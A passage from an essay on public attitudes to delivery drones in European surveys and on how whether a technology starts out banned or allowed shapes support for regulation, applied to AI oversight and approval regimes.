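The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied public opinion before most people had seen a delivery drone. For its *Study on the societal acceptance of Urban Air Mobility in Europe* (2021), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 4,000 residents of Barcelona, Budapest, Hamburg, Milan, Paris and the Öresund region between Denmark and Sweden. After seeing a video, 83% felt positive about drones and air taxis coming to their city. Respondents' main worries about delivery drones were safety (in the top three for 44%), deliberate attacks (39%)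 and the environment (36%).

People who welcomed the service also wanted high standards. Sixty-four percent of respondents said they would probably use drone delivery, even at twice the usual shipping price. In a separate exercise, respondents compared scenarios with different levels of safety, noise and visual clutter. Only 24% accepted delivery drones in the worst scenario, in which a drone was five times as likely as a car to hit a pedestrian. So at least 40% of respondents, or five in eight would-be customers, wanted the service but would not accept it on those terms. Making drones as safe as cars raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than any other single improvement.

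Wanting safe drones is different from wanting a particular law, but the study has some evidence on rules too. Seventy-four percent of respondents wanted the authorities to evaluate and publish the aircraft's environmental impact, for example through a label. At least 69% of those who felt positive about the aircraft, or 57% of all respondents, must therefore have wanted this. About half said cybersecurity rules would increase their trust, 37% said such rules would make no difference, and about one in eight said they would trust the aircraft less.

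The published results don't show whether the most enthusiastic people wanted stricter rules than the others did. As a group, people with high incomes were both keener to use drones and more worried about them. For several questions, respondents had to assume that the authorities had certified the aircraft. One of these was the question in which 56% said they would feel safe with delivery drones overhead. Some of the optimism that EASA measured may therefore have depended on respondents assuming that drones were regulated.

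A later survey by the EU-funded project AiRMOUR (2022) asked more than 1,100 people in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands mainly about emergency medical services, according to UAS Vision's *EU-Funded Project Surveys 1,000 citizens on Drones and Urban Air Mobility*. EASA's respondents had rated medical uses the most useful, so people who welcome a drone carrying blood to a hospital may be less keen on one carrying a neighbour's shopping.

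### Why the legal default matters

In the earlier model, a person gains Δr·B + Δh·H − c from a rule. Whether the law starts by banning or allowing drones can reverse the relationship between optimism and support for rules. If drones are banned, a rule that lets them fly greatly raises the realised share of the benefit, so Δr is large. But the ban also prevents most harm, and drones that are free to fly can crash, so Δh, the cut in harm, is negative. The table uses invented values, with H = 30 and c = 5.

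| Without the rule, the law | Δr | Δh | Value of the rule at B = 20 | Value of the rule at B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the technology | +0.55 | −0.25 | −1.5 | 42.5 |
| Allows the technology | −0.05 | +0.3 | 3 | −1 |

In 2013, drone companies pressed for rules because the law forbade their business and new rules would let them start, much as approval lets a drug company sell a medicine. When a technology is forbidden, people who are optimistic about it want a rule that allows it, and people who expect little from it do not. These positions reverse when the technology is already legal, as it is for most AI developers. In most countries a company can release a chatbot without asking a regulator first, so an AI executive who calls for more regulation is usually accepting a new limit.

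Some uses of AI are closer to the drone case because they need a regulator's permission. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for finding tumours in scans generally needs the FDA's authorisation. A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs state permits. Drones that use AI to fly themselves fall under the FAA's rules. People who expect a lot from these products have reason to want clear standards, because without them a regulator may refuse permission or take years to decide. A survey that asks only about "AI regulation" combines their answers with those of people thinking about chatbots.

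Amodei's proposal to let the government block advanced models that fail safety tests would move those models closer to the legal position of drones. AI companies would then have a new reason to lobby for rules, because rules could make approval quick and predictable. The history of drones also gives them a reason to resist the change. After the 2007 notice, drone companies waited nine years for a general rule on short flights, and they are still waiting for one on longer flights. Legal deadlines only partly solved the problem, since the FAA published its Part 108 proposal almost a year late.
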